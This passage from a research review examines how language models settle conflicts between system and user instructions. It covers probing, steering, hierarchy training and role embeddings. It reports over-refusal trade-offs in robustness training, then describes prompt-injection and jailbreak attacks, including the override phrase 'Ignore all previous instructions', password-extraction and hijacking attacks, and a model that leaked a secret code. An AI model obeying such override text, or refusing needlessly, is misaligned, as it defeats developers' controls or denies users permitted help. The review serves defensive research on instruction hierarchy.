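| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

The outcome depends partly on what the constraints ask for. When both constraints were in the user's message and neither had priority, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving a keyword out to including it. A model can therefore follow a system instruction because it matches one of these preferences, even if the model gives no weight to the instruction's source.

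In the final version of their study, published in 2026, Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to rival sources. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, Qwen2.5-7B followed the one with majority backing 66 per cent of the time, but followed the system's constraint over the user's only 14 per cent of the time. The figures were 62 and 24 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 78 and 48 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social rankings from ordinary text, but learn the system role only in later training. The comparison isn't quite even, because the system's constraint always came first and the user's came right before the reply, while the social prompts used both orders.

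Those models date from 2024, and some newer ones do much better. The eight open models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested followed the system instruction in between 10 and 96 per cent of conflicts, though each followed at least 94 per cent of the constraints when no other instruction conflicted with them. Their System Authority Delta is the change in compliance, described earlier, from moving a constraint into the system message. Among the Gemma 4 models it rose with size, from −3 percentage points in the smallest (E2B) to 19 in E4B and 45 in the 31-billion-parameter version. Gemma-3-27B scored 2, perhaps because its chat template has no separate system role and puts system text in the user's turn.

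Llama-3.1-8B almost completely stopped following the system instruction when the user added "Ignore all previous instructions", whereas Gemma-4-31B kept following it. Most work on model internals uses Llama-3.1-8B, so it mainly describes how user instructions override system instructions.

### Predicting the winner from the hidden state

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) expanded Geng and colleagues' benchmark to 120,000 prompts and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the last token of each prompt. Linear probes on these states predicted whether the reply would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither, with an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting. The AUROC rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32.

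Zeng's AUROC of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it pools the three outcomes (micro-averaging), which lets a probe score well by favouring the common outcome. If 90 per cent of replies followed the user and the rest were split evenly between the other two outcomes, a probe that always predicted those frequencies, whatever the hidden state, would score 0.925. The rise across layers is better evidence, although it may partly reflect the network identifying the type of conflict.

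Zeng also found that the probe direction for system–user conflicts was almost unrelated to the directions for three social conflicts (CEO versus intern, scientific journal versus blog, and majority versus minority), which resembled one another. Zeng concludes that the model handles system–user and social conflicts in distinct subspaces. However, the social prompts also have a different layout, with both constraints in the user's message, and that alone could explain why the directions differ.

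Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested how well surface features predict which instruction wins. They trained a classifier on only the identity of the conflict, the phrasing style of each instruction and which constraint the system instruction contained. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes, was 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe on the hidden states reached 0.97, at layer 26. The classifier and the best probe scored 0.75 and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.77 and 0.93 for gpt-oss-20b.

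The 17-point gap in Llama-3.1-8B probably overstates what the hidden state adds, because the surface classifier adds up a separate score for each feature and can't represent how features interact. Suppose a model always prefers prose to JSON and English to Spanish, whichever role asks. Which role wins then depends on the pair and the arrangement together, and a sum of separate scores can't represent this for both pairs at once.

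Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, put two instruction files for the same job, such as rival formats for a commit message, into one system prompt. Models mostly followed one file and dropped the other, including rules that didn't conflict with anything. In the three models they probed, a baseline that guessed the usual winner for each pair in a given order was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. For pairs the probe had not seen, they couldn't show that it beat always guessing the first file, though the test was weak because it had only 16 pairs. Neither file outranked the other, so the experiment didn't test whether system instructions take priority over user instructions.

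Further results from Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that their probes rely heavily on features specific to the kind of conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes averaged 0.68 on the category of constraint they were trained on but 0.50, no better than guessing, on other categories. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

Probes trained and tested at the end of the system message also did well in both models. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state there contains nothing about the user's message, so the model can't yet have compared the two instructions. A probe at that point can learn only which system instructions, and which phrasings of them, the model tends to follow when there is a conflict. That probe performed near chance at later positions, so the signal at the end of the prompt is different. Even so, high accuracy doesn't prove that the model has made a decision.

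### What each instruction adds to the first word

To get closer to the cause of the outcome, Zeng used logit attribution to measure how much each instruction contributes directly to the first token of the reply. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution of the prompt token at position j is

c(j) = Σ α(t, j) · [u(y) · W v(j)], summed over all heads and layers

Here t is the last position of the prompt, α and v are a head's attention weights and value vectors, and W maps the head's output into the residual stream. The symbol y stands for the token the model is about to write, and u(y) is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. C(sys) is the sum of c(j) over the system instruction, and C(user) is the sum over the user instruction.

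In the JSON example, suppose the model is about to write "Machine" instead of an opening bracket. If the user's words add 3 to the logit of "Machine" and the system's words subtract 1, the two contributions have opposite signs, which Zeng treats as evidence that the model has detected a conflict. Opposite signs occurred in 25.6 per cent of system–user prompts and 16.4 per cent of prompts that set a majority against a minority.

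Zeng reports that the higher-ranked instruction was on the winning side in 11 per cent of system–user cases and 72 per cent of majority cases. The table's caption calls these shares of all prompts, but they must be shares of the prompts with opposite signs, because only 16.4 per cent of the majority prompts had opposite signs. On this reading, the model detects system–user conflicts more often than majority conflicts but rarely resolves them in favour of the system instruction.

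However, opposite signs are weak evidence that the network detects the conflict, because two instructions can push a logit in different directions without any part of the network representing that they conflict. The first token may also be the same whichever instruction the model follows, as might happen when the instructions disagree only about length.

Zeng's method for picking the winning instruction also has a flaw. It divides each contribution by C(sys) + C(user), which reverses the signs when that sum is negative. For example, contributions of +1 and −3 become shares of −0.5 and 1.5, so the instruction that opposed the chosen token counts as the winner. The flaw doesn't affect the 25.6 and 16.4 per cent figures, because both signs reverse together.

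Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned the attribution into a causal test. They selected the heads in which the user instruction contributed more to the predicted token than the system instruction did. At those heads they multiplied the cached value vectors by 3.5 for the system instruction and by 0.25 for the user instruction. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Geng and colleagues' shorter prompts were:

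| Heads edited | Replies following the system, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Selected heads | 83.5 |
| All heads | 83.9 |
| Random half | 58.6 |
| All except the selected heads | 5.4 |

The system instruction's cached values therefore contain enough for the model to follow it, and the outcome depends on how strongly certain heads pass those values on. Emphasising the instruction in words barely changed the pattern of selected heads, which is consistent with how little it improved compliance in the smaller models. In *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, Shi et al. also report that some heads are especially sensitive to conflicts, and they fine-tuned only those heads.

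The selected heads may not be few, though, because several heads share each set of cached values, and the method edits a set if any of its heads qualifies. The random half also did well. Editing the remaining heads failed partly because of how the researchers chose them. In those heads, the system instruction contributes at least as much as the user instruction to the token the model was about to write. That token usually fits the user instruction, so amplifying the system instruction there can make the model favor the user instruction even more.

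### Reading a signal and using it

If a direction in the hidden state represents the system instruction taking priority, adding that direction should make the model follow the system instruction. Zeng tried to derive such a direction from the social conflicts, in which the model usually follows the higher-ranked side. The steering vector was the average MLP output at layer 12 for majority prompts minus the average for system–user prompts.

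Steering with the vector changed the replies but didn't make the model favour the system instruction. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the capital of China under conflicting word limits, it wrote less as the vector grew stronger, whichever role had asked for brevity. In another conflict, one role's instruction required the word "like" at least ten times and the other's required it fewer than twice. With strong steering, the model used the word 20 times when the system instruction set the minimum of ten, and 339 times when the system instruction required fewer than two.

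Zeng interprets this as a boost to instruction-following, regardless of role. But 339 repetitions look more like a breakdown, and random vectors also changed the length of some replies. The evidence is a few worked examples. The vector also includes every other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as where the constraints appear.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with directions derived from system–user conflicts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They excluded broken text from the score because, in one setting, the program counted 28 per cent of replies as following the system instruction even though 98 per cent of replies were repetitive loops.

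For each conflict, they trained a probe at layer 12, then averaged the four probe directions and added the result to the residual stream. The share of intact replies that followed the system instruction rose from 0.132 to 0.530. At a somewhat lower strength, the share was 0.395 with the average direction and 0.11 to 0.26 with the four separate directions. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each conflict and keep what the conflicts have in common.

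The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 0.156. One likely reason lies in how the researchers calculated it. If μ(sys) and μ(user) are the average hidden states before replies that follow the system and the user, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the variation within each group, that direction is

Σ⁻¹ [μ(sys) − μ(user)]

Suppose the groups differ by 4 in one coordinate, where the variance is 16, and by 0.2 in another, where it is 0.01. Multiplying these differences by Σ⁻¹ gives 0.25 for the first coordinate and 20 for the second. The resulting direction points almost entirely along the second, where the groups are two standard deviations apart, compared with one in the first. But if the later layers use the first coordinate, adding a vector along the second will have little effect.

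Many directions can separate the same two groups. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared three methods for finding one. All three classified the outcomes well, but in Llama-3.1-8B their directions had average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 would mean the same direction. So we can't tell from a probe's accuracy which direction the network uses.

Even the successful vector doesn't consistently favour the system message. For lists and greetings, it raised the system's success above 0.65 whichever constraint the system message contained, which a preference for one kind of content can't explain. For JSON and tense, it worked with only one of the two constraints in the system message. When the system message called for plain English and the user's called for JSON, the model followed the system in 85 per cent of intact replies. With those instructions swapped, as in the example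 at the start of this section, steering had almost no effect. In the JSON and tense conflicts, the vector may be promoting a kind of text more than the system role.

Razmara and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which a direction steered well although probes had failed to generalise. They calculated a "first file won" direction from 15 jobs and used it to steer the models away from the winning file in the remaining job. This flipped 38 to 49 per cent of outcomes in three models, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for a random direction. At most 13 per cent of the steered replies followed both files, so steering mostly switched which file won.

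### When other turns separate the instructions

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the point of failure in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning mentions the instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
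- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply violates it.

In one realisation failure, a model wrote that its reply must not contain a secret access code. It then turned its system prompt into pseudocode, as the user had requested, and included the access code.

Kariyappa and Suh varied the length of the conversation by placing 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges from a public chat dataset between the system instruction and a final user message that conflicted with it. At each length they used 541 conflicts over things like capitalisation, word counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 over safety. They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a judge model to classify the failures.

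Failures generally became more common as the number of exchanges grew, especially in the conflicts over format and wording. With no exchanges in between, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures were at resolution, but identification failures increasingly dominated as the conversation got longer. Gemma-4-31B shifted the same way, though it failed much less often.

Safety conflicts followed a different pattern. Gemma-4-31B complied with nearly all of them at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often in longer conversations, mainly at realisation, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mainly at resolution. So the system instruction's distance can't be the only cause of failure.

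The inserted replies may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of conflict. They came from a dataset whose writers had never seen the system instruction, so most of the replies would break a rule about capitals or bullet points. In Robinette and colleagues' experiment, earlier replies that broke the rule sharply reduced compliance. Ordinary replies don't break a rule against revealing a secret code, and the added turns reduced compliance with that rule less. An experiment that varied whether the inserted replies followed the rule could separate this effect from the effect of length.

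The main text classifies reasoning that mentions both instructions but misses the conflict as a resolution failure, but the scoring procedure in the appendix counts it as an identification failure. Some of the shift may therefore come from reasoning that mentioned the system instruction but missed that it applied. An instruction missing from the reasoning may also still have been represented in the model's hidden states.

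A smaller test suggests that the instruction often remains available even when the model doesn't follow it. Gemma-4-31B had a system prompt that included "Only respond in English", and the user later asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. It stuck to English in 61.7 per cent of cases when there was one exchange in between, and in none when there were eight. But when asked in a further message whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model almost always answered correctly, however long the conversation was. It also recognised 539 of the 541 format and wording conflicts when asked directly.

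The model still had access to the English-only rule after eight exchanges, but it did not apply the rule when the user asked for French. Its earlier replies were presumably in English, but they answered ordinary questions, so none showed the model refusing to change language.

### What a long-context probe would need

Zeng and Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed only single-turn prompts, so their results can't explain why failures change in longer conversations. Repeating the experiments with more text between the instructions wouldn't be enough. Because compliance falls with length, a probe trained on conversations of mixed lengths could predict which instruction wins from length alone. The probe would have to be compared with a baseline that is given the number of turns, the pair of constraints, and which role requested each one.

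Each conversation length would also need examples of both outcomes. In the English and French test, the model never followed the system instruction after eight exchanges, so a probe would have no examples of that outcome to learn from. Researchers would need conflicts in which the model sometimes follows the system instruction even in long conversations, with versions in which the earlier replies follow that instruction, break it or are unrelated to it.

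Two probes at the end of the prompt could then help to distinguish a failure to retrieve the system's constraint from a failure to prioritize it. One would identify the constraint, and the other would predict which instruction the model will follow. If the first probe worked after eight exchanges, the constraint would be reaching the end of the prompt but being overridden there. If it failed, the model might not be retrieving the constraint at all. To test this, researchers could take a short conversation in which the model followed the system instruction and copy the outputs of the heads that read that instruction into a long conversation in which the model followed the user. If the model then followed the system instruction, the original failure would lie in retrieving the instruction rather than in weighing it against the user's.

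## What does instruction-hierarchy training change inside a model?

Instruction-hierarchy training makes models follow the system prompt much more often when instructions conflict, but little is known about what it changes inside them. The largest studies measured only behaviour. Most of the internal evidence comes from models whose designers marked the role of every token. Other tests suggest that training can teach a model shortcuts that resemble an understanding of roles. Two studies found gains in multi-turn conversations, but neither reports results by length.

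### From written answers to checked ones

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs, and fine-tuned a model on synthetic examples to respect that order. Such training data mixes aligned examples, where the model should follow both instructions, with conflicting ones, where it should ignore the lower-ranked instruction. If the system prompt says "Answer only in French", a user's request for a short answer is aligned with it, while a request for an answer in English conflicts with it. Without aligned examples, a model could do well in training by ignoring its users.

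Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally, with a developer role added between system and user. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, starting from the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the user asks for a short description of London, the model must write a short description in French. If the user asks for the description in English, no reply can satisfy both roles, and the formula discards the user's whole request, including the subject. The formula therefore gives sensible results only when applied to one instruction at a time.

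Early versions of instruction-hierarchy training used supervised fine-tuning, which makes a supplied example reply more probable. Newer versions often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning works best for instructions that code can check.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of this kind called VerIH, with 7,192 examples that each have a checkable constraint in the system prompt. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with the constraint. For instance, one system prompt asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message asks for no special formatting. The same program can check responses before and after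 the rewrite because it tests only the system prompt's constraint.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on IHEval, a benchmark of instruction conflicts, and on a mathematics test. For all versions, the system prompt included a hint to reason about how the system and user prompts relate and to give the system prompt precedence.

| Training | IHEval, no conflict | IHEval, conflict | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
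| None | 89.0 | 46.5 | 93.4 |
| Supervised, all weights | 84.4 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Reinforcement, random scores | 86.4 | 41.1 | 91.0 |
| Reinforcement, aligned examples only | 88.5 | 54.0 | – |
| Reinforcement, VerIH | 89.9 | 63.5 | 94.2 |

Supervised training handled conflicts slightly better but made the model much worse at mathematics. Training on aligned examples alone produced a little under half of the gain from VerIH, so part of the improvement is simply better instruction-following.

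Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model, could already rank the two sources when told to. The hint alone raised its conflict score from 71.1 to 91.0, and training added only another 1.5 points.

Training also changed Qwen3-8B's reasoning. In conflicts, the share that explicitly discussed how the system and user instructions relate rose from 68 to 92 per cent. This suggests that when the reasoning restates the system instruction, the model depends less on reading the original because a fresh copy sits close to the reply. Zheng and colleagues also trained and tested a version without reasoning, which scored 45.3 on conflicts. But its score without conflicts fell to 57.0, well below the untrained model's 78.8 without reasoning, so its problems were not limited to conflicts.

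### Stronger attacks and a missing kind of conflict

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker, a second model without safety training. Each task has a high-priority instruction, a program that checks whether the reply follows it, and a blank for a lower-priority message. The attacker proposes a message for the blank, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it after seeing whether the reply passed the check. The attacks therefore get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves.

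Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Human attackers who could keep revising their attempts succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks before training and 11.7 per cent after it. The model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

One group of training tasks penalises needless refusals, for example by stating that a password is not confidential. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness to 95.7 per cent but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0 to 83.1. A model can therefore score higher on robustness while becoming less helpful.

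The gains also differed between pairs of roles. In OpenAI's internal multi-turn tests, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer. A stronger general ranking of roles should have raised all three scores, so the model may mainly have learned to give user messages less weight. The gains could also differ because the system–developer conflicts were of a different kind.

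*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) distinguishes goals (what to do) from constraints (how to do it), and argues that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals. IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite contain only conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal.

To create such conflicts, they paired system and user messages that each contain an instruction for processing the other's text. For example, the system message might contain an instruction to wrap the user message in tags, while the user message contains one to swap upper and lower case in the system message. If T(sys) and T(user) are the two operations, s the system message and u the user message, the right answer is y⁺ = T(sys) applied to u, and the wrong one is y⁻ = T(user) applied to s. They computed both answers with code, producing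 9,544 pairs.

They trained on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only a preferred and a rejected reply. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] )

where p is the model in training, p₀ the original model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

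The main measure divides a model's performance when instructions conflict by its performance on the same task without a conflict. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Training on the new pairs plus a subset of HieraSuite produced ratios 18.0 and 10.5 points higher, respectively, than training on that subset alone. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than 2 points, so the increases mostly reflect better performance under conflict.

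Surprisingly, training on such artificial puzzles helps a model refuse an installation command hidden in a software repository. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked message as its input. They tested only behaviour and leave open how the training works.

### Roles or shortcuts?

A model can pass these tests without using the role markers. The system message nearly always comes first, and attacks nearly always appear in the user's message or a tool's output, so a model could learn to obey whatever comes first or to ignore whatever looks like an attack.

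*The Illusion of Role Separation* tests a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with data in the style of Wallace and colleagues. The system prompt instructs the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. Another line, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, instructs it to ignore these constraints. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100 per cent of the time when this line was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the figures were 99.8 and 99.2 per cent, so training had made the model less sensitive to the line's source. However, a system prompt that sets a rule and then cancels it is unusual, and refusing in that case isn't clearly wrong.

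The paper's main experiments fine-tune Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each user message could be read as a request or as material for the system's task. If the system prompt says to classify questions, for example, the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" is "Hypothetical". The tests use attacks on a password checker. These attacks come from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust.

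The first shortcut was the type of task. The model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task whether they appeared in the system message or the user message, so swapping the contents of the two messages hardly changed its output. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with the opposite correct answers, removed this cue and improved the results.

The second shortcut was to rely on closeness to the start of the text. Even after the model was trained on swapped examples, adding one generic sentence before the key instruction cut its success on a simple test from 100 per cent to below 50. To separate the effect of distance from that of the added words' meaning, the researchers inserted empty tokens, or changed only the position numbers that the model assigns to the instruction. In both cases, the model gave the instruction less priority the further it was from the start.

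The proposed remedy also works through position numbers. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. The modified version gives it k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512, and fine-tunes the model with this gap in place. Distances within each message stay the same, while every user or reply token is d positions further from the system prompt. Since rotary encodings make attention scores depend on relative distance, the gap gives the attention heads an extra cue to which tokens are system text. These are the percentages of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted:

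| Attacks | Before training | Initial data | Initial data and gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped in three of the four rows, but better training data helped more. Combining the two also made the model less fragile when filler came before the key instruction. But the tests had only one user message. In a long chat, early user messages are also more than 512 tokens away from the current position, so distance would no longer distinguish them from the system prompt.

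The goal–goal pairs avoid the first shortcut, because every text-processing instruction appears in both roles. They don't avoid the second, because a model that carried out the first instruction and treated everything after it as data would get every training example right. OpenAI's gpt-oss models may have a similar weakness. Laddha and colleagues note that these models were trained to rank system over developer over user messages, but the Systemness scores in gpt-oss-20b followed position more than the role markers.

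### Building the role into the network

Role markers are a weak signal partly because they occupy only a few tokens. Three designs attach the role to every token instead. The application assigns the role, so an attacker can't forge it by typing a marker.

Instructional Segment Embedding, the design by Wu and colleagues, changes only the first step of the forward pass. The model looks up the usual vector for token m and adds a learned vector for its role (system, user, data or model output):

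x(m) = E[token m] + S[role of m]

"French" then enters the first layer as a different vector depending on whether the developer or the user wrote it. The layers run as before, but the keys and values now depend on the role. If we ignore normalisation, the role vector S[role] adds q · W S[role] / √d to an attention score, where q is the current query, W is the key matrix and d is the number of dimensions in q. A head can learn to use this term to favour system tokens.

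Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, then tested it with commands hidden in the data it had to process. Adding role vectors raised the share of these attacks that the model resisted from 51 to 66 per cent. When training also included attacks, the model resisted 99 per cent of them without role vectors. When the same attacks were arranged in an unfamiliar way, adding role vectors to this training raised the share resisted from 83 to 90 per cent.

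*ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, so ordinary fine-tuning only has to train the later layers to use it.

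Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a signal added only at the input weakens on its way through the network. Their design, AIR, adds one at every layer. Before layer j processes token i, the model computes

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + Sⱼ[role of i]

with a separate learned table Sⱼ for each layer, and does so once more after the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B with three roles, this takes (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096, or about 0.4 million, extra parameters, which is 0.005 per cent of the model.

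Kariyappa and Suh compared the designs using attacks that search for the most effective string of tokens by following the model's gradients. The table shows the percentage that succeeded:

| Model and training | Marker tokens | Role vector at input | Role vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
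| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

Applying the signal at every layer gave the best protection in all six cases. But this experiment provides no direct evidence about system prompts, because system and user instructions had the same role, and only the data had a different one.

### What the hidden states show

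*ASIDE* provides the clearest internal comparison. It trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts chosen so that the probe could not succeed from the words alone. It compared the base model with three fine-tuned versions, one using marker tokens, one using a role vector at the input, and one using the rotation.

The probe needed several layers to work reliably in both the base model and the version with marker tokens. With a role vector or a rotation, it was perfect before the first layer because those designs put the difference there, so the later layers are more informative. In those layers, the role vector's advantage faded until the probe did about as well as it did with marker tokens, while the rotated version stayed the easiest to separate throughout. This supports Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion, which they had not tested on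 hidden states, that signals added only at the input weaken in later layers.

*ASIDE* also looked for a direction in layer 15 that is active on instructions and inactive on other text. In commands hidden among the data, this direction was wrongly active on 39 per cent of tokens in the version with markers and 15 per cent in the rotated version. However, *ASIDE* found the rotated model's direction using examples in which the non-instructions were rotated, so the direction may partly detect the rotation rather than whether the model treats the text as an instruction.

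An intervention gives better evidence that the rotation affects the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced the rotated embeddings of a hidden command with ordinary instruction embeddings, without changing any words, and the model then carried out the command almost twice as often. Even without the rotation, though, hidden commands often failed.

There is much less evidence about training that doesn't change the architecture. The main experiments on IH-Challenge, VerIH and goal–goal conflicts include no probes, patching or analysis of attention heads. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used weight patching to find which weights instruction tuning had changed to make a model write in capitals, and the same method could compare a model before and after hierarchy training.

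### Training only some of the heads

FocalLoRA, the method Shi et al. use to fine-tune conflict-sensitive heads, builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

A and B have only r columns each. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that means about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) describes a related method that works on whole layers. It finds the heads that are sensitive to conflicts and adds corrections only in layers where those heads make up a large enough share, for example 5 per cent. The corrections apply to the query, key, value and attention output matrices, while the MLPs stay frozen. The model then learns from pairs of its own replies, where the better reply is the one that scores higher for following the hierarchy.

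If such a method works, changing those heads or layers is enough to improve the model's behaviour. Ordinary hierarchy training may not change the same ones, since the researchers chose which ones to train. A fair test would also train an equal number of randomly chosen heads, because editing a random half of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a large effect in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

Zeng and colleagues compared HieraSuite training with rescaling the cached values of models without that training, using a prompt that stated the hierarchy. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's IHEval score from 11.4 to 46.5 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 42.8 to 65.2, while rescaling with the prompt gave 47.6 and 65.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best result from rescaling was 37.0, compared with 41.8 for training. Much of the information needed to follow the system instruction was therefore already in the cache. Like rescaling,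 training may change how strongly later layers use that information more than how the model encodes it, but similar scores don't prove a similar mechanism.

### Do the gains last in long conversations?

Zheng and colleagues trained only on single-turn conflicts, but the gain was largest in multi-turn conversations. On the multi-turn conflicts in IHEval, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.6 with the hint alone to 84.5 after training. Without a conflict, it rose from 87.9 to 92.3. The multi-turn scores in IH-Challenge also improved, as described above.

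Neither study breaks these results down by number of turns or tokens, so we can't tell whether training slows the decline or raises scores equally at every length. A model that improved from 80 to 95 per cent at turn 2 and from 40 to 55 per cent at turn 50 would have a much better average but still drop 40 points between those turns. The experiments with role vectors, rotated embeddings and signals at every layer used only single-turn prompts. Chen and colleagues report no results by length either.

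In longer conversations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B increasingly failed because their reasoning overlooked the system instruction or its conflict with the user's instruction. VerIH made Qwen3-8B discuss the relation between the two instructions more often, which could prevent some of these failures. But hierarchy training teaches a model what to do when a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, so it may not help when there is no such request, as when a persona fades over a friendly chat or the model drops a formatting rule after breaking it several times.

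Wu and colleagues argue that the signal from a few role markers is likely to fade in long contexts and that a role vector on every token should help, but they didn't test this. Even if a head learned to use the vector to add a constant bonus to the attention scores of system tokens, it would still give them a smaller share of its attention as the context grew. The vector would still mark those tokens as system text.

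## Can the influence be strengthened during generation, and what does that reveal?

Researchers can make a model follow its system prompt more closely without hierarchy training by giving the prompt more attention, amplifying its effect on the next-token probabilities, or repeating it. Several of these methods work just as well on single-turn prompts, where there is no drift to correct, so their success is weak evidence about why adherence falls as the context grows. Comparisons between the methods provide stronger evidence.

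### More attention for the prompt

Li and colleagues designed split-softmax to counter the falling attention to the system prompt that they had seen in Llama 2. It raises the prompt's share of each head's attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to fit:

α′(t, j) = α(t, j) · π^k / π for prompt tokens

α′(t, j) = α(t, j) · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

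At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values give a stronger boost. The prompt's tokens keep their weights relative to one another, so if they include an attention sink, it will take much of the added attention.

Attention boosting, which Guardieiro and colleagues proposed in 2025, is simpler. It multiplies the weights on the instruction by a constant m in every head and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

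π′ = mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

This is equivalent to adding ln m to the instruction's scores before the softmax. Xiang's boost, s · ln((q + 1)/P), also adds to the scores, but it grows with the position q of the current token. The table shows what each method does to the share of a 500-token prompt, in per cent, if all tokens start with equal scores:

| Method | 2,000 tokens in context | 50,500 tokens in context |
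|---|---|---|
| No boost | 25 | 1.0 |
| Constant boost, m = 5 | 62.5 | 4.8 |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Length-dependent boost, s = 0.5 | 40 | 9.1 |

With the constant boost, the share still falls 13-fold between the two lengths. With the other two methods, it falls four- or fivefold, because their boost gets stronger as the share shrinks.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives in LLaMA2-chat-70B, using 20 pairs of system prompts. One alternative repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Any of these methods can damage a model if applied strongly enough, so the researchers compared them at settings that reduced accuracy by about the same amount on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

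For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally produced equal or better adherence than guidance or repetition, but the ranking changed during the conversation. Guidance did very well in the first round and poorly after that. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones.

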